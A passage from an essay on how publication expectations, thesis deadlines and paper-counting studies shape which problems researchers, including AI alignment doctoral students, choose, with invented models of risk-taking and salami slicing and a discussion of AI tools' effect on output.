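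The memo may also have been too weak to work, because it left the full CV among the documents hiring committees read. A committee that had studied two papers closely could still see that one candidate had eight and another had twenty. A department acting alone can't do much for its own students either, because they apply for jobs at other universities. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* argues for this reason that no intervention can succeed in isolation. It mentions a more drastic proposal from the computer scientist Brian Randell, a lifetime ration that would let each researcher submit only a very small number of research articles per decade. Researchers couldn't avoid this limit by applying elsewhere, but almost every conference and journal would have to agree to it.

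### Fast experiments

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer news article on alignment research and universities, points out that getting publishable results in biology or astrophysics can take an entire six-year PhD. In AI, experiments are quick and competition is fierce. A student could start one of Turner's SafeLife runs in the evening and look at the result the next morning.

A student whose experiments are quick could use the time saved to attempt something more ambitious instead of writing more papers. But committees compare candidates with one another, and that student will compete with others who wrote more papers. A biologist with one strong paper after six years, by contrast, competes mainly with people whose experiments were also slow.

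Slow projects are also riskier in a fast-moving field. Somebody else may publish first, or the models under study may be out of date by the time the paper appears. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

Rising publication expectations may lead people to choose projects by how fast they will produce a paper. In *Soaring Publishing Expectations*, a news report on a study of publication records at leading US sociology departments, the sociologist Warren, who did the study, warns that this might happen in sociology. Junior scholars might pick subfields and design projects by publishing speed, and people who gather their own data would lose out to those who use existing data. Warren had not observed anyone making such choices. Alignment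 research has a similar divide. A student can test a probe on existing datasets of film reviews in weeks, while a question that needs new data from human experts, or access to a company's unreleased model, takes longer.

The expected publication record matters mainly to researchers who are at a university or want to keep the option of going to one. Many alignment researchers work at companies or nonprofits and publish on their own sites or on the forum LessWrong. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that such people tended to say they avoided machine learning venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write papers for them, or they were too busy.

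### One paper, four authors

If committees expect more papers, young researchers might respond by salami slicing, and some people have read longer publication lists as evidence that they do. One research team found that junior evolutionary biologists at France's national research centre in 2015 had published almost twice as many articles as their counterparts in 2003, and took this as a sign of slicing.

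That inference depends on how one counts papers. *Whole counting* credits each coauthor with one paper, while *fractional counting* divides the credit for one paper among its coauthors.

Suppose four doctoral students each finish one project a year and publish it alone. Each has one paper by both whole and fractional counting. The next year they help with one another's projects and put all four names on all four papers. For that year, each student has four papers by whole counting but 4 × ¼ = 1 by fractional counting with equal shares. The group still wrote four papers, one per project. If one student had instead split a single project into four papers and published them alone, that student's count would be four by both methods.

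If slicing were the main reason for longer lists, fractional output should have risen along with the whole count. If larger teams were the main reason, only the whole count should have risen.

Equal shares are a crude assumption, and a more careful method uses the order of names. It assumes only that each author contributed more than the next one on the list, treats every division of the work that fits this assumption as equally likely, and takes the average. The author in position i out of n then gets

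Share = (1/n) × [1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n]

With four authors, the shares are about 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%. Students who rotate through these positions across four papers still end up with shares that add up to one paper each.

### Early-career researchers outside computer science

*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, November 2026) uses a version of this method that gives the second-largest share to the last author, who is often the supervisor. It covers early-career researchers at institutions in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Leibel matched author records from two databases, Scopus and OpenAlex, and kept only people whose two publication lists agreed closely. This left 90,735 researchers in the main analysis and more than 200,000 in the largest version. Leibel then counted what each researcher published in the ten years from their first paper, and compared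 those who started in 1996–1999 with those who started in 2011–2014.

| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Fractional output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

Publication lists grew by 22% to 46% in every field, or one or two extra papers per person over the ten years. But teams grew even faster, and fractional output hardly changed. To check this, Leibel repeated the analysis with 16 combinations of reasonable choices in each field, such as which database to use and how to credit authors in the middle of the list. The 8% rise in chemistry disappeared under some of these combinations. The only trend that held up was the fall in the life sciences.

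Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière reached a similar result in a 2016 study, which Leibel set out to update. They followed researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998 and found no rise in fractional output over the century. They used a different database and gave each coauthor an equal share of the credit for a paper, so the agreement between the two studies is stronger evidence than if both had used the same method.

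At least one study is an exception. Warren found that publication rates in leading US sociology departments rose even after adjusting for coauthors, so sociologists there may really have had to produce more.

Leibel's sample includes only researchers who stayed active for at least ten years, so it omits most students who left soon after the PhD. However, a further analysis of people with at least five active years gave even stronger evidence of decline. Leibel excluded physics and mathematics, where teams can be very large and papers often list authors alphabetically, and did not analyse computer science as a field.

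### Computer science

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, filled part of this gap in October 2026. They studied computer science from 2010 to 2025 using preprints on arXiv, formal publications in the DBLP database, and submissions to ICLR. They started from two identities that hold exactly in any year, if each paper's credit is divided equally among its authors:

Papers = authors × fractional output per author

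Fractional output per author = papers per author ÷ authors per paper

In 2010–2012, computer science authors on arXiv who published at least one paper in a given year averaged 1.54 papers that year, counting each paper in full for every coauthor. The average paper had 2.64 authors, so splitting credit equally among coauthors gives a fractional output of 0.58 papers per author. In 2023–2025, the averages were 2.36 papers per author and 4.75 authors per paper, which gives 0.50. The average author's yearly paper count rose by about half, while their fractional output fell by 15%.

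The same thing happened in AI and in the other two sources, though by very different amounts.

| Source and period | Papers per author | Authors per paper | Fractional output per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints, 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +53.1% | +80.0% | −14.9% |
| AI-related preprints, same periods | +69.5% | +87.2% | −9.5% |
| Formal computer science publications, 2010 to 2023 | +9.9% | +34.8% | −18.5% |
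| ICLR submissions, 2017 to 2025 | +37.3% | +43.7% | −4.5% |

Formal publications have increased much less than preprints, probably in part because more researchers now post preprints. Between 2010 and 2023, the share of formally publishing authors who also had a linked preprint rose by 25 percentage points. The jump from 1.54 to 2.36 therefore overstates how much longer a computer scientist's list of reviewed papers has become. AI still stands out, as one would expect if quick experiments raise the number of papers.

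The number of people submitting papers has grown about as fast as the number of papers. ICLR received about 24 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2017, from 25 times as many authors.

An average over all authors can be misleading when many of them are new, so Li and colleagues followed the 68,081 people who posted computer science preprints in both 2021 and 2025. The average fractional output of this group rose by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year. The average for all authors stayed almost unchanged only because about 204,000 newcomers, two thirds of all authors in 2025, averaged 0.33.

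This is the best evidence in either study that individual researchers in computing are producing more papers, even after allowing for coauthors. But these researchers were also four years further into their careers. Someone in the first year of a PhD in 2021 might have been finishing a thesis or starting a postdoc by 2025, and would probably have published more in any decade. AI writing tools may have helped too, though Li and colleagues did not test this. Leibel avoided the career-stage problem by comparing people at the same stage in different decades. Without such a comparison for machine learning, it remains unclear whether a doctoral student in AI today produces more papers than one did in 2010, after allowing for coauthors.

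The gains were also very uneven. Li and colleagues ranked authors by how many first-author papers they had published in 2018–2020 and looked at the top 5%. Among those who published as first author in both 2021 and 2025, the average rose by about a third. The median stayed at two papers a year, while the 90th percentile rose by two thirds. They conclude that rising averages don't justify raising expectations for everybody, since a committee that used the average as its benchmark would expect an increase that the typical member of even this productive group didn't achieve.

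At the median of two first-author papers a year, a student would need five years to write the "10 good papers", and many preprints never become good papers. If candidates do arrive with ten, they probably wrote many of them as one of several coauthors. Joining other people's projects is an easier way to lengthen a list than slicing, and it needn't be dishonest.

### What the counts leave out

Leibel seems right to conclude that longer lists alone are not evidence of slicing. But neither study shows that slicing is rare or that it hasn't increased, because both count papers without measuring how much each one contains.

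Suppose that in 2000 one student spent a year on a project and published it alone as one paper. In 2015, two students spent a year together on a project of the same size, split it into two papers, and put both names on each. Each student has two papers by whole counting and one by fractional counting. Fractional output per student is the same as in 2000, although each paper contains half as much. Steady fractional output per student is therefore compatible with more slicing if teams have also grown.

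Steady fractional output is equally compatible with papers getting bigger. Leibel cites an analysis which found that life-science articles from 2013 had more figures and much more supplementary material than those from the early 1990s. If a paper takes more work than it used to, researchers with a steady fractional output are doing more research than their predecessors did. But extra figures don't necessarily mean that a paper addresses a larger question, since authors may add them to satisfy reviewers.

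Author lists are also an imperfect guide to who did the work. If senior people were increasingly listed on papers they had barely worked on, fractional counting would give the real authors too little credit and make their output look flatter than it was. Leibel knows of no evidence that this has become more common.

The counts are even weaker evidence of which problems people choose. Someone who gives up a three-year problem for three one-year problems will have a longer list, but so will someone who joins a larger group and keeps working on the same problem. In alignment research, the proof by Friedl and colleagues that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system counts as one paper, and so does a test of another probe on film reviews. Somebody has to read the papers to tell them apart, as the 2015 memo asked committees to do.

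## How a thesis deadline changes which problem is worth starting

A doctoral student has to produce the expected papers before time or funding runs out. This can make a hard problem too risky for the student to start, even when the field would benefit from someone trying it.

### How long a doctorate lasts

People who finished computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 6.8 years from the start of graduate school, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. These figures exclude people who left without finishing.

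Funding can run out before a student finishes. The US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship provides three years of support, which the student can spread over five. A student who takes the median time to finish therefore needs other funding for almost three years.

Funding covers a shorter period in Britain, where full-time awards from UKRI, the main public funder of research, usually last three to four years. In its *Statement of Expectations for Doctoral Training* (2024), UKRI commits to basing its support on at least 3.5 years per student. According to the University of Sheffield's *Information for UKRI scholarship holders*, UKRI also expects universities to design and supervise projects so that students can submit their theses within the funded period. This is a sensible way to stop students running out of money, but it also means that somebody has to ask, before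 the research starts, whether the problem will fit into about three and a half years.

The time students take to finish a doctorate varies elsewhere in Europe. EUA-CDE, the doctoral council of the European University Association, surveyed 217 universities in early 2025. Full-time students took three to four years on average at 40% of them, about four and a half at 28%, and five or more at 26%. The three-to-four-year share was down from 51% in the 2017/2018 survey, although the two surveys covered different samples. The universities most often named funding as their biggest challenge in doctoral education.

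Universities also have their own reason to want papers from doctoral students, since many use those papers to judge the quality of their doctoral education. In the same survey, 68% did so always or to a great extent, while 36% relied that heavily on graduates' careers and 32% on relevance to society.

A three-year problem would leave the median American computer science PhD student almost three years for other work, but would leave a British student on a 3.5-year award six months.

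### A choice between two problems

An invented example shows how the deadline and the expected number of papers together affect the choice of problem. Suppose a small problem takes one year and has a 0.7 probability of yielding a paper worth 1 unit to the field. A hard problem takes three years and has only a 0.2 probability of success, but success is worth 30 units and still counts as one paper on a publication list.

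The student has five years and needs three papers. Five attempts at small problems produce at least three papers with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The hard problem leaves time for two small ones, and all three must then succeed:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10

The second plan is worth more to the field. Its hard problem and two small ones are worth 0.2 × 30 + 2 × 0.7 = 7.4 on average, while the five small attempts in the first plan are worth 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. A student who wants the degree still has a strong reason to choose the first plan, even though it is worth about half as much to the field.

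The chance of getting the degree changes a great deal under other rules:

| Time and papers required | Small problems only | Hard problem, then small ones |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, three papers | 84% | 10% |
| Five years, two papers | 97% | 57% |
| Five years, one paper | 99.8% | 93% |
| Seven years, three papers | 97% | 70% |

Choosing the hard problem lowers a student's chance of meeting the paper requirement on time by 74 percentage points. Two extra years reduce that drop to 27 points. Requiring one paper instead of three reduces it to 7, even without extra time. A department that wants students to attempt harder problems could therefore extend the deadline or require fewer papers.

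The hard problem's low odds of success are only part of the student's difficulty, because it also takes three years and produces only one paper. Even if it were certain to succeed, a student who needed three papers in five years would still have to succeed at both small problems, and would do so only 49% of the time.

Failed projects often leave something publishable, but the example assumes they produce nothing. If a failed attempt at the hard problem yielded an ordinary paper half the time, the student's chance of passing would rise from 10% to 29%. The example also assumes that students work alone. One guaranteed paper as a coauthor on someone else's project would have the same effect as lowering the requirement by one, and would raise the chance to 57%. Since much of the growth in publication lists has come from larger teams, coauthoring may be how some students can risk a hard problem,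 if their committees count coauthored papers.

The example also assumes that the attempts are independent, that the student knows the odds, that nobody abandons a project halfway, and that a student who misses the requirement fails the degree. In practice a supervisor might allow another year, and written rules seldom give a number of papers. The result also depends heavily on valuing success on the hard problem at 30 ordinary papers. Three years of small problems are worth 2.1 papers on average, so the hard problem is the better choice for the field only if success is worth more than 10.5. Nobody can measure this value in advance, and people who like a hard problem probably overestimate it.

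### When failure looks like idleness

A committee could remove the conflict by passing any student who had worked hard for three years on a good problem that didn't work out. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains why scientists might find it hard to reward one another this way. It adapts a hidden-action model, which economists use when one party pays another for work it cannot watch.

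Each researcher in the model privately chooses how hard to work, e, and how risky a project to attempt, r. Effort directly lowers the researcher's payoff, but risk does not. The project then produces a result of value v, which is zero if there is nothing to publish. More effort improves the chances of a good result. A riskier project is more likely to yield nothing publishable, but its publishable results are more valuable on average.

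Other scientists see only v. They can therefore attach a reward w(v) to each value of result, in the form of jobs, money and prestige, but cannot pay for effort or daring directly. Given those rewards, each researcher chooses e and r to maximise

Payoff = average of u(w(v)) − c(e)

Here c(e) is the cost of effort and u is the benefit the researcher gets from a reward. Each extra unit of reward adds less benefit than the one before, so a researcher prefers a steady income to a gamble with the same average. The scientific community sets rewards to make its members as well off as possible, within a budget that grows with the total value of the science they produce.

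If everyone could see researchers' effort and risk, the best policy would be to pay all who did the agreed work the same amount, whatever they found, because any failure would be bad luck. The same policy would work if only effort were visible, because researchers with guaranteed pay would have no reason to avoid risk.

Guaranteed pay doesn't work when effort is hidden, because a researcher could collect it and do nothing. Researchers who publish results therefore have to earn more than those who don't. But outsiders can't tell whether a researcher with no result was idle or attempted something difficult, so the extra pay that discourages idleness also penalizes researchers who take risks and fail.

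The community could compensate by rewarding major discoveries far more than minor ones. That would make researchers' livelihoods depend more on luck, which they dislike, so they settle for more equal rewards and do safer work than would be best for progress.

In a numerical example from Gross and Bergstrom, a project with effort e and risk r yields a publishable result with probability e × (1 − r), and such a result is worth r on average. At full effort, a researcher who takes a risk of 0.2 publishes 80% of the time, so the project is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A risk of 0.5 gives the maximum, 0.25, and a risk of 0.8 gives 0.16 again. If effort costs 0.1e² and the benefit to the researcher is the square root of the reward, the rewards that researchers would choose for themselves lead to an output of about 0.203, which is 19% below the maximum because researchers put in less effort and take less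 risk. A planner who cared mainly about scientific progress could reach 0.25, but the researchers would be worse off.

They proved that hidden effort leads to too little risk only for the case where effort affects nothing but the chance of publication. In a second numerical example, effort also improved the published results and risk was again too low, but they could not rule out exceptions. They also assumed that all researchers are alike and that each attempts one project. Real researchers can combine risky projects with safe ones and often salvage something from a failure.

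The model fits hiring better than graduation. A supervisor who meets a student every week knows roughly how hard the student works, so under the model, a thesis committee that trusted the supervisor could safely pass a student whose risky project had failed. Gross and Bergstrom reply that supervisors mainly reward people according to how other scientists regard their results. This seems right for academic jobs. A hiring committee at another university has never watched the student work and has reason to discount a supervisor's praise, since supervisors want their own students to do well.

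The Computing Research Association's advice to judge candidates on their best one or two papers would give proper credit to a student who solved the hard problem. But in the invented example, four out of five students who try it fail, and a close reading of their best papers would find at most two ordinary ones. Protecting these students would require some evidence that they had attempted something worthwhile.

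Gross and Bergstrom discuss Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's design and agrees to publish it before anyone knows the results. This protects researchers against a null result, but reviewers might turn down ideas that depart from mainstream opinion. The format suits surveys, clinical trials and replications better than theory. An alignment student could probably register an experiment on whether a probe still works on harder questions, but it is much less clear how they could register an attempt to prove a theorem.

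Gross and Bergstrom assume that researchers respond to rewards. Selection among laboratories could also favour safe problems, even if nobody chose them for the rewards.

### Doable problems in cancer research

Cancer research in the 1980s offers more direct evidence that students and new professors weighed these considerations. For her 1988 sociological study, *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura used interviews, documents and time spent in university and company laboratories to find out why so many researchers had moved to oncogenes, normal genes that can turn a cell cancerous.

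Part of her answer was that oncogenes gave people "doable" problems. Scientists could investigate them with existing techniques for manipulating DNA. Laboratories already had the equipment and skills, or could get them fairly cheaply. And the results satisfied the people whose approval mattered, such as funders, employers and journal editors. An important problem could still fail any of these conditions.

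Standard methods greatly changed what a student could finish for a thesis. Fujimura repeats a story from the biologist Walter Gilbert, who asked a student with no experience of DNA sequencing to sequence one gene, to test how easy the new method was. The student finished in seven months, then completed his thesis by spending another six sequencing the rest of the ring of bacterial DNA that contained the gene. By 1986 machines could do much of this work, and Fujimura notes that they routinely performed tasks that had once been thesis problems.

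Funding also moved toward oncogenes. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. One graduate student told Fujimura that he had switched his thesis from immunology to an oncogene after his professor advised, "There's the funding, go for it." A senior researcher said new assistant professors faced similar pressure. They needed a grant to keep their jobs and preliminary data to win the grant, so they had to start with something quick and cheap. This led them to avoid difficult fundamental problems and add a small piece to a field where many others were already working.

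These accounts show that some people consciously weighed deadlines and funding when choosing problems. They don't show how many did, or what the same people would have studied with ten years of secure funding. Fujimura also found intellectual excitement among almost everyone she interviewed, and the field produced important work. J. Michael Bishop, one of the scientists who promoted it, shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for work on the origin of oncogenes. Doable problems can be important, and a method that lets hundreds of beginners contribute may be what a field needs.

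Fujimura's conditions apply quite well to research on latent knowledge. Another test of a probe on existing datasets meets all of them. A test on questions that no human can answer fails the first condition, and a longer deadline alone would not change that.

### Feasibility and interest

Many scientists would say the skill lies in finding a problem that is both doable and important. Alon (2009), a biologist at the Weizmann Institute, suggested in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* that scientists plot problems by feasibility, which can be measured by the expected time to finish, and by interest, meaning how much new knowledge the project should produce. Alon thought many current projects were easy but not very interesting, and that people took on many others that were both difficult and uninteresting because they assumed hard work must be good work.

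A student using this method crosses out any problem that another problem beats on both interest and feasibility. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, along which a more interesting problem is always less feasible. In the invented example, the small problem is easier and the hard one is more interesting, so both stay on the chart. The choice between them depends on how much weight the student gives to each axis.

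In Alon's view, those weights depend on career stage. A new graduate student should start with an easy problem, because quick success builds confidence, and the second problem can be more ambitious. A postdoc has little time and needs a problem that is both feasible and interesting. A new lab head will probably spend at least ten years in a field, and might choose a grand challenge that can be split into many good smaller projects.

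An alignment student probably needs to add a third axis to Alon's two, for how much the answer would help with the intended question. Alon treats interest as personal and advises scientists to ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth. That may be good advice for someone trying to understand cells, but alignment researchers mostly want to prevent particular harms, and a problem can fascinate a student without having much to do with those harms. Turner came to think that a taste for comfortable, well-defined problems had been part of what went wrong.

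Alon also bars new students and postdocs from committing to a problem in their first three months, which they spend reading, discussing and planning. Three months is about 4% of a median American computer science doctorate and 7% of a 3.5-year British award. The wait seems worthwhile if it prevents even one wasted year, though Alon admits it may be hard for researchers with little funding or an approaching grant deadline.

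### Advice for alignment students

People who advise students on alignment PhDs mostly encourage them to resist these pressures. They suggest starting from an important goal and working back to a project, and writing a research agenda that differs from the supervisor's. They warn against crowded areas and against measuring success by the number of papers. But they point out that a beginner is unlikely to solve a major problem quickly, so they recommend combining ambitious projects with ones that will probably work.

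This is reasonable advice, but how safe it is depends on how many papers the department requires. In the invented example, the student who follows it takes on the hard problem and two small ones. That gives a 93% chance of a degree if the department requires one paper and a 10% chance if it requires three.

Advisers also argue that two or three excellent papers do more for an academic career than a long list of modest ones, because a candidate needs a strong result to present at a job interview. If they are right, the hard problem is a better choice for the student than the example implies, at least when the work succeeds. But reliance on paper counts is reportedly growing, which may weaken their argument.

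A more practical suggestion is to start with the part of a project that will reveal the most about its prospects for the time spent, even if another part is easier. Suppose one year of work on the hard problem is enough to find out for certain whether it will succeed. A student who learns that it won't can spend the remaining four years on small problems. If the degree requires three papers in five years, this option raises the chance of earning it from 10% to 62% and the average worth of the research from 7.4 to 8.5.

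In the example, students who learn that the hard problem will succeed are less likely to get their degrees (49%) than students who learn that it will fail (65%), because finishing it takes two more years and they still need two other papers. A student who cared only about the degree would therefore abandon the hard problem just after learning that it could be solved. A committee could easily remove this perverse incentive by counting one major result as three ordinary papers.

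Some advisers don't mind students publishing work that other people value more than the students do, since it can make others more willing to consider the work the students care about. But these advisers worry that students will gradually convince themselves that the publishable work was the important work all along.

### Easy problems as training

One objection is that small thesis problems are good teaching rather than a distortion, and that the ambitious work comes later. On this view, beginners have to learn how to run an experiment, write a proof and answer reviewers, and they can't learn this from a problem nobody knows how to make progress on. A student who spends three years failing at a famous question may come away with neither a result nor much skill.

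The objection is largely right about a student's first problem. Alon recommends an easy one, even though his essay starts from a complaint about scientists who choose problems to get publications and tenure. So if new alignment students were found to work on small problems, that would be poor evidence that publication pressure had misled them.

But the training argument also implies that students should move on to something harder once they have learned the basics, and the deadline and paper requirement affect whether they can. Suppose a student works on small problems until the degree is safe, then starts the hard one if at least three years remain. With seven years and three papers required, 65% of students reach the hard problem in time, and the chance of a degree is 97%, the same as for someone who never tries anything harder. With five years and three papers required, no students reach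 it in time, because the earliest anyone can have three papers is the end of the third year, which leaves only two years. If the department requires only one paper, 91% of students can attempt the hard problem within the five years.

A postdoc or professorship may give researchers a chance to work on the harder problems they put off as students, but these jobs also bring new deadlines and expectations about papers. A field could follow the same people over their careers to find out whether students who begin with easy problems later move to harder ones.

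Small training problems can also contribute directly to a large question when a supervisor has divided it into good smaller projects, as Alon suggests. For example, a new student could manage a test like the one by Mallen and colleagues, who tried probes on questions harder than the training examples. This arrangement relies on the supervisor to choose the large question well and gives the student little practice in choosing one. A supervisor who works this way would do well to keep Alon's three months, or to let the student choose the second problem.

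## Splitting one body of results into several papers

A student who needs three papers but has finished only one good project can try to split its results into three papers. Papers cut this small are called *least publishable units*, a name people usually trace to Broad's *The publishing game* (1981), a news article in *Science* subtitled "getting more for less". The problem can still be hard, since a student might spend three years solving it and only then divide up the results. But if projects that divide easily bring more credit, splitting can also affect which projects people start.

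### Duplicates, slices and series

Several practices look alike on a publication list, but editors treat them differently. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) defines two of them in *Overlapping Publications*. Duplicate submission means sending the same manuscript to more than one journal at once. The journals may disagree about who has the right to publish it, or more than one may review and publish it without knowing that another is doing the same. Duplicate publication means publishing a paper that overlaps substantially with an earlier one, without a clear and visible reference to it.

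Salami slicing involves less repetition than publishing the same data twice, because each slice reports something the others don't, such as a different outcome of the same trial. Roig still considers it about as unacceptable, because readers may assume that each paper studied a different group of people. According to University of Houston guidance, slices often share a lot of text, although slicing is not necessarily self-plagiarism.

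The mistake about samples matters most when somebody combines results from many papers, as FORRT points out. Suppose four papers each report that a probe classified 70 out of 100 test questions correctly. If all the questions are different, a reader can pool the results into 280 out of 400, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the four papers used the same 100 questions with slightly different prompts, the reader has little more than one test, with a standard error of 4.6 points. A reader who doesn't know the questions were reused will think the estimate is about twice as precise as it is.

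Researchers who split a study into several papers can avoid the problem by disclosing that the papers are related. Elsevier's factsheet *Guide to Salami Slicing and How to Prevent It* (2018) accepts separate papers on the important outcomes of some studies if each paper has a clearly defined hypothesis and is presented as one section of a much larger study. Most journals also ask authors who suspect that a manuscript contains fragmented data to tell the editor and enclose the related papers, including unpublished ones.

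Split papers are harder to detect at machine learning conferences. Submissions are anonymous, so NeurIPS reviewers can't easily look up what else the same people have sent elsewhere. The organisers can catch near-identical submissions to their own conference, but they are much less likely to notice a group that sends one part of its results to NeurIPS and another to ICLR some months later.

Disclosing that two papers share data also solves only part of the problem, because a committee that counts papers will still count them as two.

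### How often researchers slice

Slicing has rarely been measured well. In *Is there such a thing as "Least Publishable Unit"?*, Budd and Stewart (2015) identified research funded by the US National Institutes of Health in three months of two leading medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They then searched Medline, a database of medical papers, for everything else by the same researchers and for papers that acknowledged the same grant. Each researcher had several papers from a single grant.

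This is weak evidence of slicing, because a grant often pays a whole group for years and a funder would be disappointed to get only one paper from it. To show slicing, someone would have to read the papers and judge whether they belonged together. People who publish in these two journals are also unusually successful, so they may not be typical.

In a 2007 study, *Multiple publication on a single research study*, Lutz Bornmann and Hans-Dieter Daniel counted the articles that came from individual doctoral projects. They used the records of 96 applicants for fellowships from a German biomedical research foundation, who had listed every article from their projects. Each project produced between 1 and 16 articles, with a median of 3. Projects with more articles received more citations in total, and each additional article added more citations when the articles were long.

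Splitting may therefore bring more citations as well as a longer publication list, but the study doesn't support splitting results into as many papers as possible. It also doesn't prove that splitting caused the extra citations, because a project that found more would probably have produced both more articles and more citations, however its author divided it.

In *Scientific Salami Slicing*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2018) describes an extreme case, a set of 33 papers about one study in the *Archives of Iranian Medicine*. Neuroskeptic calls this absurd in a passage quoted by Improbable Research's *Scientific Salami Slicing* (2018), and adds that it is very common to see three or four papers from a project that could have been one, though this is an impression rather than a count. Three or four slices in different journals are harder to spot than the 33 papers, which one journal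 published together.

Collyer (2019), in *'Salami slicing' helps careers but harms science*, drew on her interviews with senior academics to conclude that evaluation by quantity leads even successful researchers to question their earlier research decisions. People who did well under the system have little obvious reason to exaggerate its faults, though they may misremember their own motives.

None of this gives a rate for any field, and neither do the paper counts by Leibel and by Li and colleagues.

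### When a second paper pays

A small invented model shows when splitting is worth the trouble. A researcher has six units of new content, where a unit might be one experiment, and can publish them as one, two, three or six papers of equal size. Each accepted paper earns 10 points of credit, whatever its size. Each submission costs F points, for the work of writing the paper and getting it through review. Reviewers accept small papers less often than large ones, and the researcher submits each paper once. The expected gain from n papers is then

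Gain = n × (10 × chance of acceptance − F)

In the last two columns of the table, credit depends on content instead. The six units together earn 10 points, so each of n papers earns 10/n.

| Papers | Units in each | Chance of acceptance | Gain if F = 3 | Gain if F = 1 | Credit by content, F = 3 | Credit by content, F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
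| 3 | 2 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 10.5 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.20 | −6 | 6 | −16 | −4 |

When every paper earns the same credit, the researcher does best with two papers if each submission takes 3 units of work and with three if it takes 1. Two papers become better than one when the work per submission falls below 4 units, and three become better than two when it falls below 1.5. Six papers are never the best choice, even if submitting takes no work, because reviewers reject four out of five of them. If credit depends on content, one paper is best in both cases, because splitting only adds work and lowers the chance of acceptance.

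Reducing the overhead of each submission benefits this researcher but no one else. When the overhead falls from 3 to 1 and the researcher submits three papers instead of two, the expected number of published papers rises from 1.2 to 1.35, but the expected amount of published content falls from 3.6 units to 2.7. Reviewers also have three submissions to read instead of two.

Researchers resubmit rejected papers, which makes thin slices much more attractive. Suppose the researcher keeps resubmitting every paper until a venue takes it, with the same chance each time. If each submission deducts 1 point, the gains for one, two, three and six papers become 8.75, 16.7, 23.3 and 30, so six is now best. Getting all six accepted takes 30 submissions on average, compared with 1.25 for the single large paper, and volunteers have to review every submission. If each submission deducts 3 points, the researcher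 would lose 30 points on average by splitting the work into six papers.

Time limits the strategy even when writing takes little work. A paper with a 0.2 chance of acceptance needs five attempts on average. If each attempt takes about four and a half months, as at NeurIPS, that adds up to almost two years. A student close to a thesis deadline can't count on having that long, so the deadline probably discourages the thinnest slices as well as hard problems.

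The model gives committees a reason to change how they give credit, but someone has to read the papers to credit their content. A limit on the number of papers is easier to administer. In the proposal that Garfield quotes, Angell would have limited reviewers to three articles from any one year and perhaps ten from any five-year period, and candidates would not have listed the rest. Under the five-year limit, a researcher who finishes one project a year could split each project into two papers and list them all, but could not regularly do the same with three. Stetten would have let applicants choose about a dozen papers from their whole career, so his limit would discourage splitting more as a career went on.

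### AI tools and the cost of a paper

AI tools have made it much faster to write up a result, and sometimes to get one. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, timed the work on *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, a study of submissions to arXiv, the site where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before review. An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and drafted the text in about 3.75 hours, with about 60 instructions and replies from Contaldi, who estimated that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

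This is one person's estimate, for a study that needed only public data, but it implies a saving of roughly nine tenths. In the invented model, a saving half that size would cut F from 3 to just above 1.5, almost low enough to make a third paper worthwhile.

It is harder to establish how much AI has raised the output of ordinary researchers. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported that scientists who began drafting with language models then posted 24% to 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. They dated adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged any of a scientist's abstracts as AI-assisted.

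*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that dating adoption from a researcher's first flagged paper can create a false rise in output. Suppose a detector flags every paper with probability 0.2, regardless of who or what wrote it. It will flag at least one paper in 20% of months with one paper, but in 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of months with three. The month of the first flag therefore tends to be busy. The month before it tends to be quiet because, by definition, it has no flagged papers. In a simple version of the calculation, output in that quiet month averages 80% of normal, so later months show a 25% rise by comparison, although the researcher's habits never changed.

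Renault and colleagues then repeated the original analysis with flags that had nothing to do with AI. Their reconstruction of the published result gave an average rise of about 43%. Flagging papers whose abstracts contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%, and flagging papers at random gave about 35%. Running the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed still gave a rise of about 12%.

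In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the artifact is real but argued that it is too small to explain their finding. The size of the artifact depends on how many papers get flagged, so they made random flags as common as the detector's. The rise after a real flag was still about 13% larger than after a random one, and about 20% larger with a stricter detector.

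They also tried designs that avoid the problem. In one, they identified AI users from 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. It had risen by 17% to 25%, depending on the detector's threshold. But this comparison has no control group, so the increase includes the effects of anything else that changed in those two years. In a more cautious design, they compared new users with similar authors who had not yet been flagged, some of whom would start using AI later, and found a difference of about 7%.

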